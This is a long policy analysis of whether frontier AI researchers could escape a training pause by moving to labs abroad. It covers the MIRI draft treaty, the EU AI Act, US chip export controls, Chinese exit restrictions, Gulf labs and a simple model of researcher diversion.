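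Switzerland is easy to overlook because it is outside the EU and absent from most lists of AI powers. Google has one of its largest engineering centres in Zurich. OpenAI opened an office there after hiring three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich team in December 2024, and Meta hired all three away about six months later. Labs are willing to open offices where the people they want already live. If Switzerland stayed out of the restriction, a lab could offer researchers in Paris or Munich a job a few hours away by train.

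Some countries matter because they supply AI hardware. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in that hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on the chips. If Taiwan and the Netherlands joined, they could help keep new chips from countries that stayed out, but they could not remove the chips those countries already had.

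A country outside the treaty could exceed a low limit with few chips. About 1,000 Nvidia H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a month, but a run of 10^27 operations would take 100,000 of them about ten months. Many countries could therefore offer Hannah work banned under a low limit, but very few could offer her work at today's frontier.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The MIRI draft describes in more detail how a halt might work.

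The United States and China would lead the halt. They would be the first members of an executive council that could act only unanimously, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the system day to day. Under the proposal, nearly every other country would ideally join, and the halt could last for decades.

Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, which is one tenth of the limit in the House version of the Sanders and Casar bill. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could not use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. This would stop a lab from using large amounts of reinforcement learning to improve a model it had trained before the agreement.

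The draft also covers small groups working in secret. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Even under favourable assumptions, a training run on 16 of these chips would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. If Hannah and a few friends bought 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, they could experiment but not build a frontier model in any useful time.

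Under the Sanders and Casar bill, Hannah could test new training methods on small models during a pause. The MIRI draft would stop much of that work. Countries would have to ban research that improves frontier models, and runs that needed approval could use only methods on an official list. The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Hannah could move into one of those fields, but she couldn't use the halt to prepare better methods for when it ended.

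Each government would write and enforce its own research ban. The draft requires members to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". A state can claim jurisdiction over its citizens abroad, so this wording would allow laws that still apply to researchers who leave. The chemical weapons treaty explicitly requires such laws.

Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, few enough for governments to monitor. Officials would interview researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs, which would be evidence of illegal research. These inspections might catch Hannah if her team used her idea in a monitored facility, but not if she kept it in a notebook or told a colleague in a country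 outside the agreement.

Non-members would generally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, under what the draft calls a "presumption of denial". They could still rent chips in member countries, where monitors would check that nobody used them for banned training, but the draft suggests that members could end this access too. If a country went on developing superintelligence anyway, members could use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and might eventually take stronger action to disrupt the work. Even if no law forbade Hannah from taking a job in Abu Dhabi, the lab there might then run out of chips or become a target for sabotage.

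In defending their plan, Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing alone would not last, because better methods would let training runs below the threshold achieve more each year. They add that a single invention can bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. If this argument is even roughly right, an agreement that left Hannah free to improve training methods would have to keep lowering its threshold.

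Another objection is that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computing. The paper accepts this, but argues that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument will persuade readers who expect someone to build a controllable superintelligence soon, but others would be accepting surveillance of a whole profession to prevent something they don't expect to happen.

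The most practical objection is that no government is ready to agree to any of this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and propose starting with transparency and measures to build trust. They also admit that a country could break out of the agreement quickly because its chips would still exist. Their plan relies on other members detecting this and intervening in time.

### Why the EU AI Act does not stop training

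The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign labs that put their models on the European market. If Hannah's lab sells its newest model in Germany, the lab has to comply even though its researchers and chips are in the United States.

A developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, or earlier if it knows that the model will pass. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report major incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

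None of these duties caps the size of a training run. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts models built solely for scientific research. A lab in Paris could therefore train a model with 10^27 operations, study it and put it aside without breaking the Act.

The exemption is narrower than it looks for a lab that plans to sell in Europe. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run, so the developer should begin assessing risks well before release. This might lead a cautious lab to delay or change a run. But if the Commission kept the finished model off the European market, the lab could still sell it in America and Asia, and Hannah would keep her job.

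A market rule could do more if Europe refused to buy anything from a company that had broken a training limit anywhere. The EU will apply similar pressure from December 2027, when it bans products made with forced labour, including those made abroad. A ban on buying from AI companies that broke the limit could cost an American lab a great deal of revenue. It would have much less effect on a Chinese lab that gives its models away, or on a Gulf lab whose government pays for the work.

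### How the Netherlands and Japan followed the United States on chip equipment

The controls on chip-making equipment are a recent test of how much of an American restriction allies copy. The United States adopted its rules in October 2022, including the restriction on US persons at Chinese plants. American suppliers then complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could take their business. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but didn't publish it.

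Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list from 23 July 2023. Dutch rules that took effect on 1 September required licences to export certain machines outside the EU, including ASML's more advanced models for printing chips with deep ultraviolet light. Both governments could now refuse to license sales to China, though neither named China in its rules.

Japan followed the United States after about nine months, and the Netherlands after almost eleven. Chinese factories bought heavily in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 46 per cent in the third quarter of 2023. ASML said it was mostly filling older orders, so the delay probably explains only part of the increase. But the delay still gave Chinese buyers time to take delivery of machines that would later need a licence.

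The Dutch controls were also weaker than Washington wanted. In October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to some older ASML machines because they contained American parts. The Netherlands took over licensing these machines in September 2024. Three months later the United States put new controls on foreign-made chip equipment but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. This gave allies a reason to adopt similar rules, since Washington might otherwise regulate their companies directly.

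Neither country matched the American restriction on people. Both controlled some software and technical knowledge as well as machines, so a Dutch engineer could not freely take ASML's designs to Shanghai. EU law also required people living in member countries to get permission before giving some technical assistance connected with weapons or military uses. But a Dutch or Japanese citizen could take an ordinary job at an advanced Chinese chip plant, while an American might need a licence for the same job.

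If allies copied a pause in the same way, they would stop frontier training at home but let their citizens do it elsewhere. Owen would lose his work in London but could lawfully continue it in China, while Hannah could not. The allies could prevent this, since EU sanctions routinely bind citizens of member countries wherever they are, and British sanctions law does much the same. The Dutch and Japanese governments chose a narrower rule in 2023, but they might choose a broader one if they thought frontier training itself was dangerous.

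### Where governments stand

On 21 September 2026, more than 20 world leaders called for binding safety measures on frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose leaders endorsed the statement. They want mandatory testing and asked UN members to consider an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The statement has no legal force and sets no threshold. It also does not propose a slowdown outright, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes.

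*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Even if every signatory banned frontier training, Hannah could continue it in California, Owen in London and Wenjie in Beijing. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wanted governments to enforce existing laws and punish executives instead. Such enforcement could make labs more careful, but it would not bar anyone from frontier work.

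Trump told the UN General Assembly the next day that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). On 23 September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that national legislatures should make the rules, as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports. Kratsios's rejection of a global regulator leaves room for matching national laws, but an administration that opposes strict limits at home is unlikely to ask its allies to adopt them.

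France and Britain took part in a later initiative, the Paris Call, which President Macron announced on 9 November. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down. The announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the commitments lacked enforcement power, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. A lab could keep all these promises and still train larger models.

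The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September is even further from a limit on training. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments describing its purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would fit the early, trust-building stage of MIRI's plan, but neither government has said it is working towards the later stages.

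Even the channel for reporting incidents needs new national rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is close enough behind the American labs to believe it can catch up, which gives it less reason to accept a freeze.

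For now, no international agreement would stop a lab in London, Beijing or Abu Dhabi from giving Hannah a frontier training run. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. At the same summit, Trump again opposed any "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027, but it has proposed international standards, not a limit on training.

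## Chinese and Gulf employers, and the chips they depend on

If America's allies restricted frontier training and China and the Gulf states did not, Hannah could still look for that work in Beijing or Abu Dhabi. Chinese labs already train large general models and have hired senior staff from American ones. Gulf governments have the money for frontier work but less experience of it. Both rely on advanced chips whose export the US government can allow or block, though China relies on them less because it also makes its own.

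### Researchers who have moved to China

Three headhunters in China and San Francisco helped about thirty researchers move from the United States to China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before. 이 reports these numbers in *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로… 中의 AI 인재 ‘귀환 가속’*, citing a Financial Times report from that month. They cover only these headhunters' placements, so other researchers may have moved without their help, and part of the increase could come from the three winning more business. The numbers also don't show how many of the thirty had worked on frontier models.

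Several people who moved in 2025 and early 2026 certainly had. Wu Yonghui spent 17 years at Google, where he worked on its Gemini models and became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind. ByteDance hired him in February 2025 to lead basic research at Seed, its main AI unit, and he reports directly to the chief executive. Yao Shunyu helped OpenAI develop agents that operate a computer and write research reports. He joined Tencent in December 2025 as chief AI scientist, in charge of its language models and the computing systems that train them. Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Gemini according to The Business Times' *归国者*, joined Alibaba in January 2026.

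All three moved before the American pauses of 2026, so a slowdown can't explain their decisions. But their new jobs show that a Chinese firm can offer someone like Hannah control over a research programme as well as pay. Others moved for reasons largely unrelated to frontier training. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, founders and recruiters describe a selective pattern in which people who build devices go to China for its engineers and suppliers. A robotics engineer who moves to Shenzhen takes her skills with her, but she isn't continuing work that an American pause would have stopped.

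Few Chinese employers could give Hannah her old job. A recruiter quoted in *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) estimated that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pretraining. Those companies also recruit from one another. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed over the past year, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent, about as many as the three headhunters brought from the entire United States.

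### What the larger samples measure

Most Chinese researchers who were already at American institutions stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, examined a random sample of papers from the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of the 675 authors, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

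The sample is small, so ten departures out of 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per cent. It also covers AI research in general, and 40 of the 87 who stayed were professors. The study classifies institutions by where they are headquartered, so a researcher who moved from California to an American company's office abroad could count as having stayed. Even a low rate of departure can matter a good deal to the country that receives the people. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

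The Carnegie Endowment's September 2026 study looks at a new group of authors instead of following the old one. China's lead in that study comes in large part from people who never left the country. Of the authors with a first degree from China, 69 per cent worked there in 2025, up from 57 per cent in 2022. The share working in the United States fell from 32 to 21 per cent, according to Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재, 美보다 中 택했다… 한국은 4위로 부상*. The two studies are compatible because established researchers can stay in the United States while fewer new ones arrive.

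The 2026 study also compared where researchers took their first degree with where they work now. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes the result as 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States for every one person who made the opposite journey. This ratio is easy to misread because it does not count returns to China as moves. A Chinese graduate who spends ten years at Google and then returns to Beijing counts as working in their country of origin, so Wu and Yao, who both took their first degrees in China, would not count as having moved there.

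The Economist measured returns more directly. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 per cent had gone back to China in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2025, The Business Times reports. These figures include people who returned straight after a doctorate, so they don't show how many left American labs. EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* adds that the effects of recent US visa limits and research cuts may not be visible yet, because many researchers chose where to study or work years earlier.

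The Carnegie study suggests that Wenjie's case is common. Its figures imply that about 36 per cent of the sampled researchers working in the United States earned their first degree in China, though some will have since become US citizens or permanent residents.

### Why a move to China can be hard to reverse

If Wenjie went to China during an American pause, he might be unable to come back when it ended. WAM's *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* (27 May 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that some senior AI staff at private Chinese companies now needed official approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg's fuller account, in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. Officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer, so a former researcher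 at a leading American lab is an obvious candidate.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and China's industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May. The number of people on the list is unknown.

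China has published one relevant rule, State Council Order 841, which took effect on 15 September. Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken export-control or similar rules in a way that may endanger the security of China's industry or technology. Officials must normally explain the decision in writing, but can withhold the notice if it might affect national security. The order sets no maximum length for a ban, and the government had issued no detailed guidance when National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* described the order.

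吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, treats the order as the legal basis for the wider travel approvals. The Chinese lawyers Song and Guan read it more narrowly, saying that it creates no new approval system and that officials can't use it against someone merely because of their job or employer. Article 4 supports their reading because it requires a violation. The order therefore doesn't explain why a DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule would need permission for a holiday. China's immigration authority told Global Times, in *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), that the order would not restrict normal travel. That could be true of the order even if separate approvals exist.

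More researchers could soon risk violating Chinese export controls. In October Beijing proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and computing clusters, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If the controls took effect, a Chinese citizen who took a training recipe to a foreign lab might violate them, and Order 841 would then allow a travel ban. Song and Guan already advise companies to review export controls and confidentiality before an employee joins an overseas competitor.

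Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens, so Hannah, Vikram and Owen would have more freedom to leave. But China's general entry and exit law lets the authorities stop foreigners from leaving if they are criminal suspects or if a court has ordered them to stay during an unfinished civil case. If Hannah's Chinese employer accused her of taking trade secrets, she could be barred from leaving during the dispute.

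These controls may make Chinese labs less attractive to the people they most want to hire. Bloomberg noted that engineers with international ambitions might also leave China earlier in their careers, before officials take an interest in them. Beijing's policy could discourage Wenjie from joining a Chinese lab even though American law allows it.

### Economic-espionage prosecutions

American law doesn't generally forbid Wenjie from joining a Chinese company, but he could go to prison for taking his lab's secrets with him. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, stealing a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, or up to 15 if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls or sponsors.

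Prosecutors used both parts of the law against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer they accused of copying more than 1,000 files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and founded another. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

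The uploads left records that a jury could examine. If Wenjie copied nothing and used only what he remembered, prosecutors would find theft as hard to prove as his old lab would in a civil case.

Other prosecutions have failed. In 2015 the Justice Department charged Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, with sharing restricted technology with China. It dropped the case after experts explained that his emails described a different device. Sheehan and Zhuang write that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers collapsed, and cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. In another survey, of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Far fewer of the researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed through those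 years did leave, but a wave of new cases during a slowdown could push out people who had planned to stay until the slowdown ended.

### How chip controls reach a Chinese lab

If Wenjie joins Alibaba in Hangzhou and takes no secrets with him, US law no longer restricts his work. It still affects Alibaba's chip supply through the foreign-direct product rule.

The rule treats some foreign goods as if they were American. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. US export controls would not normally cover a Taiwanese product sold to a Chinese customer. Under the rule, they do if the maker used certain American software or technology, or equipment based on such technology, and if the product and its destination are on the Commerce Department's lists. Every plant that makes leading AI chips uses American equipment, so a Taiwanese seller may need US permission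 to supply a Chinese company. The department used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced AI chips for China in October 2022.

These restrictions apply to whoever makes, sells or ships the chips, but Wenjie's team may have to wait weeks for enough computing time to test an idea.

A Chinese firm can't avoid the licence requirement by opening an office in another country. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the requirement covers any company outside the United States whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement dates from November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring. Companies had become unsure about it in May 2025, when the Bureau stopped enforcing newer parts of its chip rules. Owen could therefore join a Chinese company in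 London and find that it couldn't buy new advanced chips, while a British competitor nearby could.

The guidance doesn't require legitimate data-centre operators to switch off or stop servicing chips they already have. It also doesn't cover what happens when a Chinese company moves its headquarters. Manus, an AI company that began in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and later agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. Beijing ordered the parties to undo the deal, and two of Manus's founders were reportedly unable to leave China during the investigation. Moving headquarters can thus help a company with American chip rules but cause trouble with the Chinese government.

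The controls leave Chinese labs short of chips, but the labs can still do a good deal. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the rules of the time. A run of 10^27 operations would need about 300 times as much computing, which would be beyond most Chinese companies. Huawei and other domestic suppliers make up for part of the shortage, and in January 2026 the Bureau agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. A dozen or so Chinese employers are probably realistic options for a researcher who designs training methods, but most of them have almost no suitable work for one whose skill is managing the very largest runs.

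### Renting chips through the cloud

The Commerce Department has long treated renting computer time as a service, not as an export of the machine. A lab in Hangzhou can therefore train a model on rented American chips in a Malaysian data centre without the chips or the researchers crossing a border. An American cloud provider may still need a licence if it knows the customer's model is for weapons or military intelligence.

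In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which should make this harder. The requirement limits the supply of new chips to local data centres but has much less effect on chips already installed there.

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), which would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as it controls exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate passes it too. Under such a law, the Malaysian data centre might need a licence to rent chips to Wenjie's employer. Another proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. That would help officials find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show them who is using a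 chip over the internet.

Some companies have moved researchers closer to the chips instead. The AI company MiroMind arranged work visas in Japan and Singapore for some of its Chinese researchers so they could use computing power abroad, according to The Business Times. Such arrangements became politically sensitive after the Manus case, and Chinese regulators warned the company in March 2026. Its backer, Chen Tianqiao, then separated the Chinese and global businesses, banned them from sharing code and reduced the movement of staff between them. American chip rules gave the researchers a reason to leave China, but Chinese officials wanted them to stay. Wenjie could face the same conflict if he joined a Chinese lab that depended on a foreign cluster.

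### Gulf labs and their record

The Gulf's best-known developers of general AI models are in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It was one of the strongest models then available to download, though weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) develops the K2 models. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group with close ties to the ruling family, builds data centres and has worked on Arabic models. Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025 to build data centres and its own Arabic model, ALLaM.

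Falcon 180B shows that these labs lacked engineering expertise. It has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual estimate took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-V3 took slightly fewer operations 15 months later and was a far better model. Some of that progress came from methods published by then, but much of it came from DeepSeek's own engineering. Two years after Falcon 180B, MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built on Alibaba's Qwen instead of training one from scratch.

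An experienced American researcher like Hannah could therefore make more difference in Abu Dhabi than in Hangzhou, provided there were enough chips. She would bring knowledge that the Abu Dhabi lab didn't have, while Alibaba already employs people who have run large training jobs. She could advise on a data mix by herself, but a frontier run also needs specialists in networks, chips and software, and the Gulf has few of them.

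Hannah might not have to move at first. In 2025 MBZUAI set up an Institute of Foundation Models with laboratories in Silicon Valley, Paris and Abu Dhabi. If her own lab paused voluntarily, she could work for the university in California. A US statute would stop frontier training there, but the university could then offer her a job in Abu Dhabi, as Mistral could in Paris.

### The conditions on Gulf chips

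The United States has required licences for advanced AI chips going to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates since late 2023, partly because it feared that China would get access to them. None of the three Gulf states makes comparable chips, so Washington can decide how many chips a Gulf lab receives and what the lab must do to keep receiving them.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. If each chip matches about two and a half H100s, one company's allocation could perform roughly 10^27 operations in a year at 40 per cent of peak speed. That is enough for a frontier training run, although both companies bought chips to serve customers as well as to train models.

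American companies will control a large share of the other chips in the region. Microsoft runs data centres in the Emirates, and G42 is building Stargate UAE, a large site in Abu Dhabi where OpenAI will be a main user. A US ban that covered American companies abroad could stop them from using those chips for frontier training, even if the local owner of the buildings did not object.

Licence conditions can affect individual workers too. The press reported in December 2024 that a licence for Microsoft's data centre in the Emirates required the company to keep out people from countries under US arms embargoes. The restrictions reportedly covered people who were in China or worked for Chinese organisations. If a future licence excluded all Chinese citizens, Wenjie could legally take a job in Abu Dhabi but couldn't use the cluster.

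The table shows the position under current US law, before any slowdown.

| Researcher | Job at a Chinese lab in China | Job at a locally owned lab in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah | Lawful, except for knowing support of weapons or military intelligence | Lawful, but a chip licence may limit the work |
| Vikram | As for Hannah, and a long absence endangers his green card | As for Hannah, with the same risk to his green card |
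| Wenjie | Lawful once he leaves the United States, but he may then need Chinese permission to travel | Lawful, but a licence may keep Chinese citizens away from the chips |
| Owen | Lawful after any notice period and non-compete | Lawful after the same delay, but a chip licence may limit the work |

### Could licence terms alone close the Gulf exit?

Washington could license chip exports on the condition that the buyer not use the chips for a training run above a certain number of operations. Nvidia, for example, could ship chips to G42 only after G42 accepted that limit. If G42 broke it, the Commerce Department could refuse further licences or add the company to its Entity List, which would cut it off from most American technology. Congress has exempted most export-licensing decisions from ordinary court review, so G42 would have little chance of overturning the condition by suing.

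Such a condition would leave Hannah free to take the job, but moving would not let her escape the slowdown. She could build a medical model or work on a smaller system, but if she knowingly directed a forbidden run she would seriously risk punishment, because export rules forbid anyone to knowingly help break the terms of a licence. The same would apply to Vikram, Wenjie and Owen, although American prosecutors would have more trouble reaching Owen or Wenjie abroad.

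The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came close to this idea. It limited where companies could send the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some models trained abroad on American chips. The rule did not restrict training itself, but it gave officials a way to link a chip's origin to the model that a foreign lab made with it. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements.

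Timing would matter more than legal authority. A limit written into a licence before delivery binds the buyer from the start. If Washington adopted the limit only after G42 had received 35,000 chips, it would have to threaten the company's future supplies, software or repairs to get it to accept new terms, and the chips would keep working in the meantime.

A slowdown would also make old chips more useful. The computing power used for leading models has grown about four- or fivefold a year, so a lab that couldn't buy new chips would normally fall far behind within two years. But if American and allied labs stopped at today's level, the lab in Abu Dhabi could catch up using the cluster it already has. Refusing new licences would hurt a Gulf lab less during a slowdown than during a race, unless the earlier licences limited training.

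Chinese chips could weaken the threat further, because a Gulf government might accept the loss of American hardware if Huawei could supply enough chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export rules, because their makers had probably relied on American technology. A Gulf company that also wanted Nvidia's products would have to take that warning seriously. Beijing might also restrict supplies, since its October 2026 proposal on AI exports includes computing clusters. For now, a Gulf lab that gave up American chips would probably lose much of its computing power, but that could change during a pause of several years.

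The US government might also be reluctant to refuse licences for chip sales to the Gulf. Those sales are part of wider deals that include Gulf investment in the United States, and American firms want to run data centres in the Gulf. Refusing the licences would put some of that business at risk. During a voluntary pause by a few labs, a president would have little reason to take that risk, since the labs' American competitors would still be training models.

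A negotiated limit might be easier to keep. The Emirates, which endorsed the September 2026 call for binding safety measures, might agree to limit training in return for a steady supply of chips for other uses. Inspectors would still need access to the data centres. Without that access, G42 could report that it was using its chips to answer customers' questions while a team that included Hannah used them to train a new model.

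## Whether researchers take the next exit or stay when one closes

A Gulf lab could train a frontier model in breach of its chip licence only if enough people like Hannah agreed to work there. Their decision would depend partly on their other options. When a law closes one exit, some who would have used it take another, which is called diversion. The rest stay, which here means giving up frontier work. They might move to other projects at their lab, wait for the slowdown to end or leave AI altogether.

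### A simple model of diversion

Suppose a share s_j of researchers would choose option j if every exit were open, with staying as one of the options. A law then closes exits whose shares add up to c. The simplest assumption is that researchers who lose their first choice divide among the remaining options in the same proportions as everyone else, so each remaining option's share becomes s_j / (1 − c).

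The table applies this formula to 1,000 researchers. The starting numbers are invented, and the results are rounded.

| Choice | All exits open | US startups closed | Foreign offices and allied labs closed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 500 | 714 | 909 |
| US startups | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign offices of US firms | 80 | 114 | 0 |
| Labs in allied countries | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| China and the Gulf | 50 | 71 | 91 |

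Closing US startups removes 30 per cent of the original choices, so the number of people making each remaining choice is divided by 0.7. The number of leavers falls from 500 to 286, but the number going to China and the Gulf rises from 50 to 71. Closing foreign offices and allied labs as well raises the share of choices removed to 45 per cent. Only 91 people then leave, all of them for China or the Gulf.

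In this example, the wider restriction cuts departures by more than four fifths but nearly doubles the number of people who join Chinese and Gulf employers. A government that mainly wanted less frontier work worldwide would probably accept that, but one that feared a Chinese lab taking the lead might not, because 41 extra people who know good training recipes could help that lab a great deal.

### When most people would not consider an exit

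The formula works badly when some options are much more alike than others. In an example economists use, half of a town's commuters drive, a quarter take red buses and a quarter take blue ones. If the company withdraws the blue buses, the formula predicts that two thirds of their passengers will drive, but nearly all of them would take a red bus. A researcher who had planned to join a startup in San Francisco might likewise accept a transfer to London but never consider Hangzhou.

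Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 researchers would ever work in China or the Gulf. When every exit is open, 50 of them do, and the other 50 divide among the remaining options in the same proportions as the 900 who rule those employers out. If the law closes US startups, 59 people go to China and the Gulf, compared with 71 under the original formula. If it also closes foreign offices and allied labs, all 900 stay and 66 of the willing 100 go. That is 16 more than when every exit is open, compared with an increase of 41 under the original formula. If 300 people were willing, 83 would go under the full restriction.

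The formula can also underestimate how many leavers would go to the places still open to them. It assumes that people who lose their exit are as ready to stay as anyone else, but someone who was about to leave a paused lab probably cares more than most about continuing the work. A few Americans in China's chip industry gave up their citizenship after the United States restricted their work there. If all 500 leavers in the example were that determined and would work anywhere, closing the other exits would send them all to China or the Gulf. That is very unlikely, but the estimate depends heavily on whether researchers would rather take a distant job or stop.

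### People who faced a closed exit

A 1985 change in Michigan law made it possible to test whether inventors move elsewhere when they can't freely join local rivals. The legislature, apparently without meaning to, repealed the state's 1905 ban on non-compete clauses while rewriting antitrust law. An inventor who had signed such a clause could now be sued for joining a rival in Michigan, while ten other states, including California, still refused to enforce the clauses.

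Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, used US patents, which record where each inventor lives and works, to track inventors in Michigan and similar inventors in the ten states. Before the change, 0.24 per cent of the Michigan patents in their sample showed that the inventor had changed jobs and moved to one of those states since their previous patent. Afterwards, 0.32 per cent did. In the comparison group, moves to another of the ten states fell from 0.20 to 0.13 per cent of patents, so Michigan's rate doubled relative to that group's.

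Moves from Michigan to states that enforced non-competes fell relative to the comparison group, which suggests that inventors were not leaving only for other reasons, such as trouble in the car industry. The same test showed no significant effect in Ohio, which had not changed its law.

The increase came mainly from well-connected inventors. The rate rose from 0.21 to 0.51 per cent among those with more collaborators than the median and fell slightly among the others. If frontier researchers behaved the same way, few might leave because of a slowdown, but those who left could disproportionately be the people who know most about how a whole team works.

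However, most inventors stayed. The comparison contains only about 50 recorded moves in more than 23,000 patents, and earlier research had found that non-competes also reduce job changes within a state. Those who left Michigan needed no visa and could do the same work in California. The study is therefore good evidence that some people move to another state when changing jobs in their own becomes harder, but it is little evidence of whether Hannah would move to Abu Dhabi.

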